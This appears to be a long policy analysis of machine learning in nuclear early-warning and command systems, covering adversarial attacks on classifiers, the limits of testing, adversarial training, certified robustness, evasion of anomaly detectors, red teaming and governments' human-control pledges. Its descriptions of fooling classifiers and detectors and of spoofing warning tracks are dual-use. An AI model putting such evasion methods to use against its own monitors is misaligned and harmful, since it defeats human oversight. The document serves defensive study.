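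Fear of losing its forces can push a state towards launching early. In 2018 Geist and Lohn described this happening in Russia, which had once planned to rely on mobile missiles. Its leaders apparently came to doubt that these would survive an American attack, and invested again in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. The silos probably wouldn't survive either without a special defence system, so Geist and Lohn expected Russia to plan to launch during an attack rather than after it. They thought this could put its leaders under great pressure to launch first in a crisis.

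Johnson writes that Chinese planners worry more about false negatives because they fear a disarming American strike, while the United States generally focuses more on avoiding false positives. Johnson uses both terms only for mistakes about whether a weapon is nuclear. The same ambiguous data might therefore alarm Chinese planners more than American ones.

If a state waits for detonations before it launches, false sensor data can't cause a launch by itself. The Soviet Perimeter system worked this way, even though it was automated. The accounts that Horowitz and colleagues cite describe light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory rather than missiles in flight.

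Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating has its own dangers. Leaders may die before they can give an order, so they may authorize other officers in advance to launch. An explosion also shows that someone has used a nuclear weapon but not who, and a third party with a real bomb could exploit that uncertainty.

### Errors that come through other systems

A false picture could also come from the many systems around the warning network, which worry Shanahan more than the network itself. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a very large number of conventional sensors, weapons and intelligence tools feed or could feed into them. Small errors could spread through these connections and compound before they reach a leader.

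A program that searches drone video might mistake fuel trucks for missile support vehicles. A language model repeats the mistake in an analysis for conventional commanders, who move aircraft closer as a precaution. The rival sees the aircraft and disperses its own forces. Nuclear planners now have reports of both support vehicles and dispersing forces, which seem to confirm each other even though a single mistake led to both. The missile warning network has worked correctly throughout, and the president may not know that AI was involved.

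A deceiver might prefer this route because the outlying systems probably have weaker protection than NC3. It also gets around the safeguard of checking outside reports against the state's own sensors, because the rival's forces really have dispersed and satellites will show the dispersal.

Shanahan gives no example of an error that reached a nuclear decision this way. The argument rests on how closely the systems are connected, which makes the risk plausible but hard to measure. Shanahan recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would prompt useful questions about the language model's analysis, but the report of dispersing forces would carry no such label because it came from ordinary observation.

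The speed of AI in conventional war could also affect nuclear policy. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the fear that a country could lose a fast conventional war before its leaders had time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared this might adopt launch on warning or give commanders launch authority in advance. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if nobody had tampered with the warning system.

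### Predictions that prompt pre-emption

A government may try to stop missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or strikes on launchers. The Pentagon calls this "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that AI predictions of an imminent launch could encourage such strikes. Strategic warning would then lead directly to the use of force, with no missile plume or radar track to check it against.

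An early example of such predictions going wrong is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during NATO's Able Archer exercise. No enemy had corrupted the data, but one who knew which signs the program counted could have tried to produce them.

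The New Republic's modern example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI to support strategic decisions. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 were accurate. The New Republic suggests that 78 percent may not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. That is surely right, but the figure covers all of the software's predictions, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how well the software would predict a launch.

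Even a program with a much better overall record could be poor at predicting launches. Imminent launches are so rare that the program could be right on 99 percent of days and still be wrong most times it predicted a launch, as with the sensor alarms described earlier.

Prediction can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but better information could have that effect. Whether it does depends on how the government responds. A government that destroys a launcher because of a prediction, instead of waiting to see whether the prediction was right, may never find out and may record a false prediction as a success.

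Pre-emption is also technically hard because a mobile launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn report that covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, on submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight. Cruise missiles fired from close by might need only one or two warheads, but the opportunity would last minutes, leaving an attacker little time to question the prediction. A rival that saw such weapons gathering near its borders might also fire its missiles before it lost them.

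Given these figures, a pre-emptive strike against Russia or China, which have many launchers spread over a large territory, looks very unlikely to succeed. A government might more plausibly attempt one against a small arsenal such as North Korea's.

### Would machine learning reduce the danger or add to it?

Supporters of automation expect better detection to prevent false alarms. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, said AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning but insisted that the president alone must decide on nuclear use. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, properly used, could process information quickly, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

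Geist and Lohn also argue that governments feel pressure to launch while under attack so that they can be sure of retaliating, which makes a malfunction far more dangerous. More reliable warning would reduce the conflict between ensuring retaliation and avoiding a mistaken launch. They add that a state confident it can predict escalation may take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

Johnson accepts that machine learning could reduce false warnings and mistakes by tired people, but expects reliance on it to be destabilising. Johnson points to the lack of real training data and the risk of manipulation, and fears that commanders might act confidently when they should be cautious. Shanahan also thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Horowitz, citing Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, lists similar dangers, including machine miscalculation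 and the loss of human pauses that might stop escalation. In the 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin frames the question as one of weighing benefits against drawbacks.

The two camps partly agree. Horowitz and colleagues, who see many benefits in automation, wrote in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control, partly because nobody had solved the problem of adversarial examples. They placed more trust in older, rule-based automation, at least in predictable settings.

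The claim about time is probably the weaker part of the optimistic case. Software can't lengthen a missile's flight, and radar can't detect a missile until it comes into view. Faster processing could save some of the remaining minutes, a valuable but limited gain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, raises the possibility that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, using up the time it saved. It also notes that governments could gain time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that nobody has properly compared these with AI.

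The claim about false alarms is stronger, but it mainly concerns accidents. A program might eliminate nine out of ten alarms caused by sunlight and still give an opponent a new way to cause a false alarm. Both sides could therefore be right, one about accidental alarms and the other about alarms an opponent causes deliberately.

Horowitz acknowledges that no empirical evidence settles the dispute, and suggests that the answer changes over time. At first people trust a new technology too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The danger is greatest early on. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops likewise thought the riskiest time was just after AI made something new possible.

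This model fits everyday tools better than missile warning. People learn how far to trust a program by seeing it succeed and fail. But warning crews have never seen a real nuclear attack and may never knowingly encounter a serious deception, so they could work with a program for decades without learning how it handles either. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might be useful to guard against automation bias.

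Horowitz argues that militaries have a strong incentive to avoid unreliable systems, and that those confident they could retaliate after an attack have little reason to risk relying on AI. Less secure states, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted. According to Johnson, both have much less capable warning systems than the United States. The states with the most reason to automate may therefore have the fewest other sensors to expose an error.

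Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts, most of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey shows how common the concern is, but it isn't evidence of how a particular warning system would behave.

### Automating the response

In a 2019 article that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that new weapons leave too little time to respond to a first strike. They go much further than most optimists by suggesting that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to preserve deterrence. Such a system could make retaliation more certain, but it could also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm.

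Schwartz and Horowitz tested another possible attraction of automation, that it makes nuclear threats more believable. A leader who can't stop a launch is like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. They ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

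Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one form, and members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The second public experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

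| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No clear difference | Support down about 9 percentage points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 percentage points | Higher | No clear difference |

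In the first experiment, making the threat explicit also raised the share of people who thought Russia was likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the warning. That share rose from 35 to 56 percent, whether or not the threat was automated.

The results for MPs are the most relevant because MPs are closest to real decision-makers. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia, but it did not make the threat more credible to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. The experiments offer some evidence that automation could help a state coerce others, though Schwartz and Horowitz stress that this is no reason to adopt it.

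The scenario also made automation look more useful than it might be in practice. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government might struggle to prove this, and Johnson warns that if it failed, it would have given up control without making its threat more credible.

The experiments did not test deception, but the automated threat would be unusually easy to exploit. Its trigger was a NATO missile or strike aircraft over Estonia, so a third party could potentially cause a nuclear launch with a convincing false track of one conventional aircraft, without having to fake a nuclear attack.

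## How could a warning system be shown to resist deception?

Before a government let machine-learning software advise its warning officers, it would need to know how often the software makes mistakes. It could run the software many times and count the failures, but confirming the very low failure rate that nuclear warning requires would take an enormous number of runs. Even a test with no failures would be poor evidence of how the software would handle deliberate attacks.

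### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a program passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would have made a clean record even less likely. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons by which 100 operations without a disaster rule out only a disaster rate above about 3 percent. By the same rule, testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that warning software raises a false alarm on fewer than one in a million harmless heat sources. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

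The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three million images of the same oil fire provide little more evidence than one. Developers could perhaps collect enough examples of different fires and flares, because satellites detect them constantly, but they have no comparable supply of attacks. If a program recognised all of 300 recorded test launches, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1 percent, and that limit would apply only to similar launches.

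The same rule applies to operating time for a system that runs continuously. Showing that it produces less than one false attack warning per century would require about 300 years of operation without one. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) about software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

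Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults become harder to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if each test ran a thousand times faster than normal operation. A repaired or retrained program is also a new program, so its record of failure-free operation starts again from zero. This is a problem for learned classifiers, because retraining is one of the main ways to defend them. Developers can also argue from good engineering practice or from backup components, but Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that each type of argument runs into limits as the requirements become stricter.

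A newer approach estimates the chance that a system will fail in a way testers have never seen. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 1,000 trials reveal four failure types that each occurred once, the chance that the next trial reveals a new type is about 0.4 percent. But developers who check this figure after every trial may stop when a lucky run has made it too low. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on this chance that stays valid whenever the developers decide to stop. It assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use, or differ from it in a known way.

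### Why an opponent escapes the limit

All these methods estimate how often a program fails on inputs that arrive by chance, so they don't account for an opponent who searches for inputs that make it fail.

If coin tosses decided the direction of each of the 1,000 shifts in the linear classifier example described earlier, more than 900 would have to go in the harmful direction to hide the launch. Random testing would practically never produce this, even in trillions of trials, but an attacker who knew the weights could find the right combination with one calculation.

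Testers can run such attacks themselves, as researchers now routinely do, but the result depends on how good the attacks are. A program that answers correctly 75 percent of the time under the best known attack could be much less accurate under a better one.

### Training on attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training. While the network learns, a program keeps constructing adversarial examples against it and adds them to the training with the correct labels. In the notation used earlier, training looks for the settings θ that achieve

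minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ (delta) is the alteration, and ε is the most it can change any one input number. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within that limit. In practice, a program can only approximate this maximum with a few attack steps, so adversarial training provides no guarantee, although it has withstood attacks better than most alternatives.

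*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four strong networks on a sample of 1,000 photographs. The table shows some of these results alongside those for the undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues examined. The attacks on the defended networks came from AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods.

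| Network | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 10 categories | 3% of its range | 94.8% | 0% |
| Average of 98 defended networks, 10 categories (Bunzel) | 3% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| The most robust of those 98 | 3% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 30 defended networks, 1,000 categories (Bunzel) | 1.6% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Best of the four strong networks, 1,000 categories (Reznik and colleagues) | 1.6% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

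Even the most robust network in the ten-category test lost 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Without an attack, it was wrong about 13 times as often as the best undefended network, which classified 99.5 percent of the same photographs correctly. Some of that difference comes from the networks' designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the 98 defended networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average without an attack. In a warning system, lower accuracy on unmanipulated data could mean more false alarms from sunlight and fires, or more missed launches.

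Adversarial training also protects mainly against small changes of the kind used in training. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which two defended networks gave different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other defended networks, which had played no part in making the images, matched individual people's choices 67.3 percent of the time, while people matched each other's choices 81.3 percent of the time. A network that resists tiny alterations can therefore still misjudge a decoy that most people would recognise.

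### Guarantees for small changes

Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. In the method called randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and reports the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label's share of the answers is *p* and the noise has standard deviation σ (sigma), then no alteration smaller than

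R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the reported label. *R* measures the alteration as a whole: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and 99 percent agreement, *R* is about 1.16. A radius of 1.5 would take 99.87 percent agreement.

*RRISE* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any alteration within the radius, whatever its source, so a cleverer attack can't defeat it. There is a small chance of error because the program estimates *p* from a sample. The guarantee is also only that the label won't change, so it can hold even when the label is wrong.

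The radius is also small. A standard test photograph contains about 150,000 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.5 covers a shift of about 0.4 percent in every value, or a change in just two values from one extreme to the other. A printed patch like those RAND put on a Jeep changes far more than that. Even at this radius, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certified correct answers for only 32.7 percent of photographs in 1,000 categories. The method's ordinary accuracy was 72.3 percent, although the two figures may come from different noise settings.

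The same radius would allow much larger changes to each reading in a satellite's small spot of heat, because the change would be spread over far fewer readings. This may not help much in practice. A person can still recognise a noisy photograph because it has so many pixels, but the same noise could hide a missile plume that covers only a few.

Certification also takes time. The original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph and more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 photographs, or nearly two minutes each, according to *RRISE*. Using many processors at once would be faster, and *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result, but a warning system would have to certify every input.

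### Spotting altered inputs

An anomaly detector looks for signs of tampering and sends suspicious inputs to a person, rather than trying to classify them correctly, but it can also be fooled. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and evaded every one with attacks designed for it. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich list later failures of the same kind, including a 2020 evaluation that broke all 13 defences it examined.

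Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a mathematical reason for this record. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of an image within distance ε, and accepts the original. Then anyone with unlimited computing power could use it to build a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2:

1. Take an altered image at most ε/2 from the original. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
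2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is among them.
3. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so by assumption its label is correct.

The search is far too slow for practical use, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors. It does show that an extremely good detector would imply an extremely robust classifier. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

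More recent detectors are trained against attackers who know about them, with mixed results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) added a second network that rejects an input when there is too little support for the first network's answer. They tested it on altered photographs that had already fooled the first network and were designed to fool the second as well. In the ten-category test, about 57 percent got past both. That rose to about 96 percent with a type of attack the second network hadn't trained on, which limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. With one other set of photographs, the unfamiliar attack succeeded less often, at 38 percent. The second network also rejected 5.6 percent of unaltered photographs. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a different defence that raised accuracy under attack from close to zero to 39.6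 percent, or to 27.2 percent when the attack was also designed to evade its detector.

A warning system that can't confidently classify a heat source must still decide how to respond to it, whereas a photo service can leave a doubtful picture unlabeled. If the system treats rejected inputs as harmless, an attacker can hide a missile by making it look suspicious. If it treats them as attacks, an attacker can cause a false alarm more easily. Sending them to officers for review is the sensible choice, but at a rejection rate of 5.6 percent, 10,000 harmless heat sources would produce 560 referrals. An opponent could trigger more referrals to keep the officers busy.

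### Safeguards around the classifier

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich conclude that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. The system around a classifier therefore has to limit the damage when the classifier fails.

Authenticated data links are the most direct protection against false messages. A sensor signs each message with a secret key. The message also needs a time or serial number, or an intruder could record a genuine alarm and send it again later. If test equipment used different keys from live sensors, test data would be much less likely to reach a live display, as it did at NORAD in 1979. The signature has to come from the sensor itself. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages as they were being assembled, and a signature added after that point would have authenticated them. Authentication can also block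 a true warning, because a receiver with the wrong key would reject it.

Separately built models help only if they fail on different inputs, and using separate teams doesn't guarantee that. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would predict. Testing may not reveal this problem. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion hours. They could actually fail together a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, and 100 years of testing would probably still include no joint failure. For learned models, the best precaution is probably to use different training data and different sensors as well as different programmers.

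With raw sensor readings, officers can check whether a display matches what the sensors measured, as they did in 1979. Modern satellites produce too much data for anyone to read directly, so officers would need a simple display whose data doesn't pass through the learned model or its computers.

A rule-based check running alongside the learned model could apply the tests of a missile's track described earlier. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a small program follows such rules. Nobody can prove that a learned classifier identifies missiles correctly, partly because nobody can fully define what a missile looks like to a sensor. But a rule that requires a ballistic path could reject a real weapon that manoeuvres, so it would be safer for the check to report a disagreement to officers than to cancel the alarm.

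Finally, the system needs a way to operate without the model. Hays calls for "graceful degradation", meaning that one failed component reduces performance without disabling the rest. The United States has such a fallback now, because fixed rules and trained people still handle most tactical warning. It would lose the fallback if it retired the old software or let the crews' skills fade. An attacker might also deliberately trigger the switch to the fallback to face a slower system.

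The table applies these safeguards to the four places where false information can enter.

| Safeguard | Staged scene | False data in a link or computer | Corrupted training data | False intelligence or media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated links | No help: the sensor sends a genuine measurement of a staged scene | Blocks false messages unless the intruder has the key or controls the sensor | Shows who supplied a recording, but not whether its label is right | Helps with signed images from known suppliers, but not with anonymous posts |
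| Separately built models | May disagree if the trick exploits a quirk of one model | No help if both read the same false data | Helps if the models learned from different data | Little help if both read the same posts |
| Raw sensor readings | Expose a trick aimed at the classifier, but not one that fools the sensor | Expose false tracks if the readings arrive by a separate route | Let an officer see a plume that the model ignored | Let an analyst return to the original image and its source |
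| Rule-based check | Rejects objects that don't move like missiles | Rejects inconsistent tracks, but not a careful simulation | Unaffected, because the rules don't come from training data | Can count copies of one report as one report |
| Operation without the model | Removes the model's quirks, but not a good decoy | No help if the older system uses the same link | Removes a backdoor, once somebody suspects it | Analysts read the sources themselves, more slowly |

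Several of the safeguards would work well against corrupted training data. But a real rocket mistaken for a nuclear missile would get past nearly all of them, so officers would need other information, such as advance notice of the launch.

### Red teams and risk assessments

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes red teaming, in which testers attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, as part of a standard assessment for AI in US nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model produces false content under realistic conditions, using sensitive military data where necessary. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks to see how the software and its operators respond together.

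Testing people and software together is the best part of the proposal. A classifier that errs once in a thousand attacks may be acceptable if officers catch the error, but dangerous if they don't. Testing the classifier or the officers alone wouldn't show whether they would.

The memo's proposals for attack testing and independent oversight are less convincing. It proposes testing against "a range of known attacks", but most of the failed detectors had also passed tests against the attacks known at the time. They failed when someone studied the particular defence and designed an attack for it. A useful red team would therefore need full knowledge of the system and enough time to design new attacks. Under the memo's plan, STRATCOM would also help write the framework and then lead its use together with the Pentagon's chief AI office. STRATCOM knows the operational needs best, but it also wants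 to use the technology. A red team that reported to someone outside the command would have less reason to test the technology leniently.

Even when a red team is good, its failure to deceive a system is only weak evidence that the system resists deception. Suppose ten independent teams, each as capable as the opponent, all fail. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 26 percent on the next team's chance of success. Red teams are therefore far more useful for finding faults to fix than for certifying that there are none.

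In February 2025, the US apparently had no official guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop that month knew of none. The workshop report lists early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, while the Federation's memo puts it among those with significantly higher stakes. They differ partly because the workshop report was referring to older, rule-based software that combines data streams. A framework for judging such proposals would therefore have to assess the type of software and what happens after it gives a wrong answer, rather than rate "AI in early warning" as a single category.

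### What secrecy prevents

Hays also recommends independent audits with red teams and continuous checking, but says these are harder when companies keep their software private and when secret information is divided too much among groups that can't see each other's work. For example, an auditor who is allowed to examine the classifier but not the data link can't test whether a false message would reach the president's advisers.

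Publishing a warning classifier would give every opponent the knowledge needed for a white-box attack. But keeping it secret may help less than expected, since secrecy gave the defender little protection in RAND's experiment. Researchers found the flaws in published defences because they could examine and attack them, and a secret defence may have similar flaws that far fewer people have looked for.

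Governments could allow some outside checking without releasing the software. They could give cleared specialists from other organisations full access, or have outsiders attack a similar model trained on public infrared recordings. They could also publish how many trials a test included, how large a change it allowed, and whether the attackers knew the defence. The Federation's workshop report says that conceptual work on comparing AI with other options can be unclassified. These measures wouldn't let the public verify the result for the real system, but they would show whether the test could find a serious weakness.

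Published reports by two senators and Congress's auditors set a precedent for disclosing more, describing NORAD's false alarms in enough detail for outsiders to understand the failures. Those investigations came after the software had already displayed false attacks.

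## What human control have governments promised?

Several governments have promised that a person, not a machine, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have also promised human control over actions "critical to informing" that decision. Only this second promise plausibly covers warning software, which does not launch weapons but affects what a leader believes.

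Suppose an intruder inserts false missile tracks into a warning network. A machine-learning program that combines the sensor data reports an attack with 97 percent confidence, an officer forwards the report, and the president orders a launch. The government would have kept any promise of human control that covers only the launch decision, because a human made that decision.

If a government has promised human control over the information used in nuclear decisions, it clearly breaks that promise when a warning program sends its assessment straight to the president. If an officer reads the program's score and forwards it without checking anything, the government can argue that a human was involved. The promise offers real protection only if the officer has to compare the score with sensor readings that arrived by another route.

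A promise about decisions is even harder to apply to a missed attack. If software dismisses real missiles as harmless, nobody considers using nuclear weapons, so there is no decision for the promise to cover. A promise about information might apply, since discarding a real launch is surely critical to what leaders know. But to keep that promise, people would have to review some of what the software rejects as well as what it reports.

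Shanahan argues that the growing consensus on human control of launch decisions draws attention away from the risk that AI in and around nuclear systems will give leaders false confidence in their information.

### The promise that covers information

In a 2022 working paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. That may be an advantage, because the promise then also covers fixed-rule software.

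The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. General Cotton repeated the promise to Congress in March 2025. According to Hays, the review also lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the first of which is detection, warning and attack characterisation. The United States would find it hard to argue that this function is not critical to informing the president.

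It is less clear what the promise requires. American warning software already generates alerts automatically and people verify them afterwards, so "in the loop" evidently doesn't mean a person performs every step. The published wording also doesn't specify how much time or independent evidence the person in the loop must have.

An attempt to spread the promise more widely failed. The US State Department drafted a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI for other governments to endorse. The first version contained the promise in nearly the same words, but Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

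The three governments have nevertheless stood by the commitment. France repeated it on behalf of all three, including the word "informing", in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on 31 October 2025. For the United States, this statement is better evidence than the posture review, which a new administration can replace, because it shows that the promise survived the change of president. The promise is still a political commitment, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

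### Promises that cover only the decision

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought China into the consensus, but the wording does not cover warning or intelligence. China could let software assess an attack without a human check and still comply, as long as a person then decided whether to launch.

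Biden left office two months later. The United States is still committed to the broader promise it made with France and Britain, which includes human control over carrying out a decision, so his departure matters less for the American commitment. China's public commitment depends much more on the 2024 statement. The UN General Assembly was still citing that statement in December 2025. The statement has no procedure for renewal or review, so the main evidence that it still stands is that neither government is known to have withdrawn it.

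India took a similar position on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told a UN disarmament debate that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like Biden and Xi's statement, Tewari's was a statement of principle about the decision itself.

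Russia's position is less clear. A 2025 General Assembly resolution listed existing declarations by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom and urged other states to follow. Russia's absence from the list suggests that it had made no explicit pledge, although the list may be incomplete. Russia voted against the resolution, but so did the United States, France and the United Kingdom while repeating their own promise, so the vote doesn't show that Russia rejects human control. Still, a clear public statement from Russia would be especially valuable because it inherited a system designed to pass on launch authority automatically.

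### What Congress has written into law

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". As Hays quotes it, the section lists three ways AI could do so: by interfering with how the weapons function, how forces check that a message comes from the command authorities, or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision.

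All three tests concern the weapons or the orders sent to them. In the falsified-assessment example, the weapons work properly, the president's order is authentic and human crews carry it out, so the launch passes all three. The section would apply much more directly to a deepfake of the president ordering a launch. A lawyer could argue that comparing two sensors is also a "nuclear safeguard", but Congress wrote "should" and put the sentence in a statement of policy, which gives officials much room for interpretation. Such statements don't normally lapse at the end of the fiscal year, so this one presumably remains in force.

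The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the separate subtitle on AI that Congress placed in the cyberspace title of the defence act for fiscal 2026. It isn't clear that anything in the act extends section 1638 to warning data.

For fiscal 2027, Congress considered several new controls. One amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, appears to bar AI that would enable the autonomous or semi-autonomous use of nuclear weapons. It also lists systems that the secretary of defense finds an unacceptable risk to human control, such as those that have resisted shutdown. Neither description would cover a warning program that follows its operators' commands but treats false data as genuine.

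A more relevant proposal, the House Armed Services Committee's bill, would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension would regulate software that helps commanders decide whom to attack, even if a person fires the weapon. But missile warning is a different function, and the extension wouldn't obviously cover it.

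The Senate's version of the annual defence bill reached the floor calendar on 15 June, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, mainly on party lines, as ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) reports. Neither version binds the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on one text and the president signs it.

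### The United Nations votes

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, its first attempt to address the subject. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against it, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

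In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as well as launch decisions. For a country that counts early warning as part of NC3, as the United States does, this includes warning software. The Assembly was more specific about launch decisions, urging nuclear-armed states to adopt policies under which these systems remain subject to human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The program in the example gave a false assessment to people who were free to reject it, so it did not initiate a decision.

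The preamble addresses deception more directly, warning that "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" could produce misleading outputs and lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. The paragraph containing this warning had less support than the resolution as a whole. In a separate vote recorded by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, 104 states approved it, 7 opposed it and 47 abstained.

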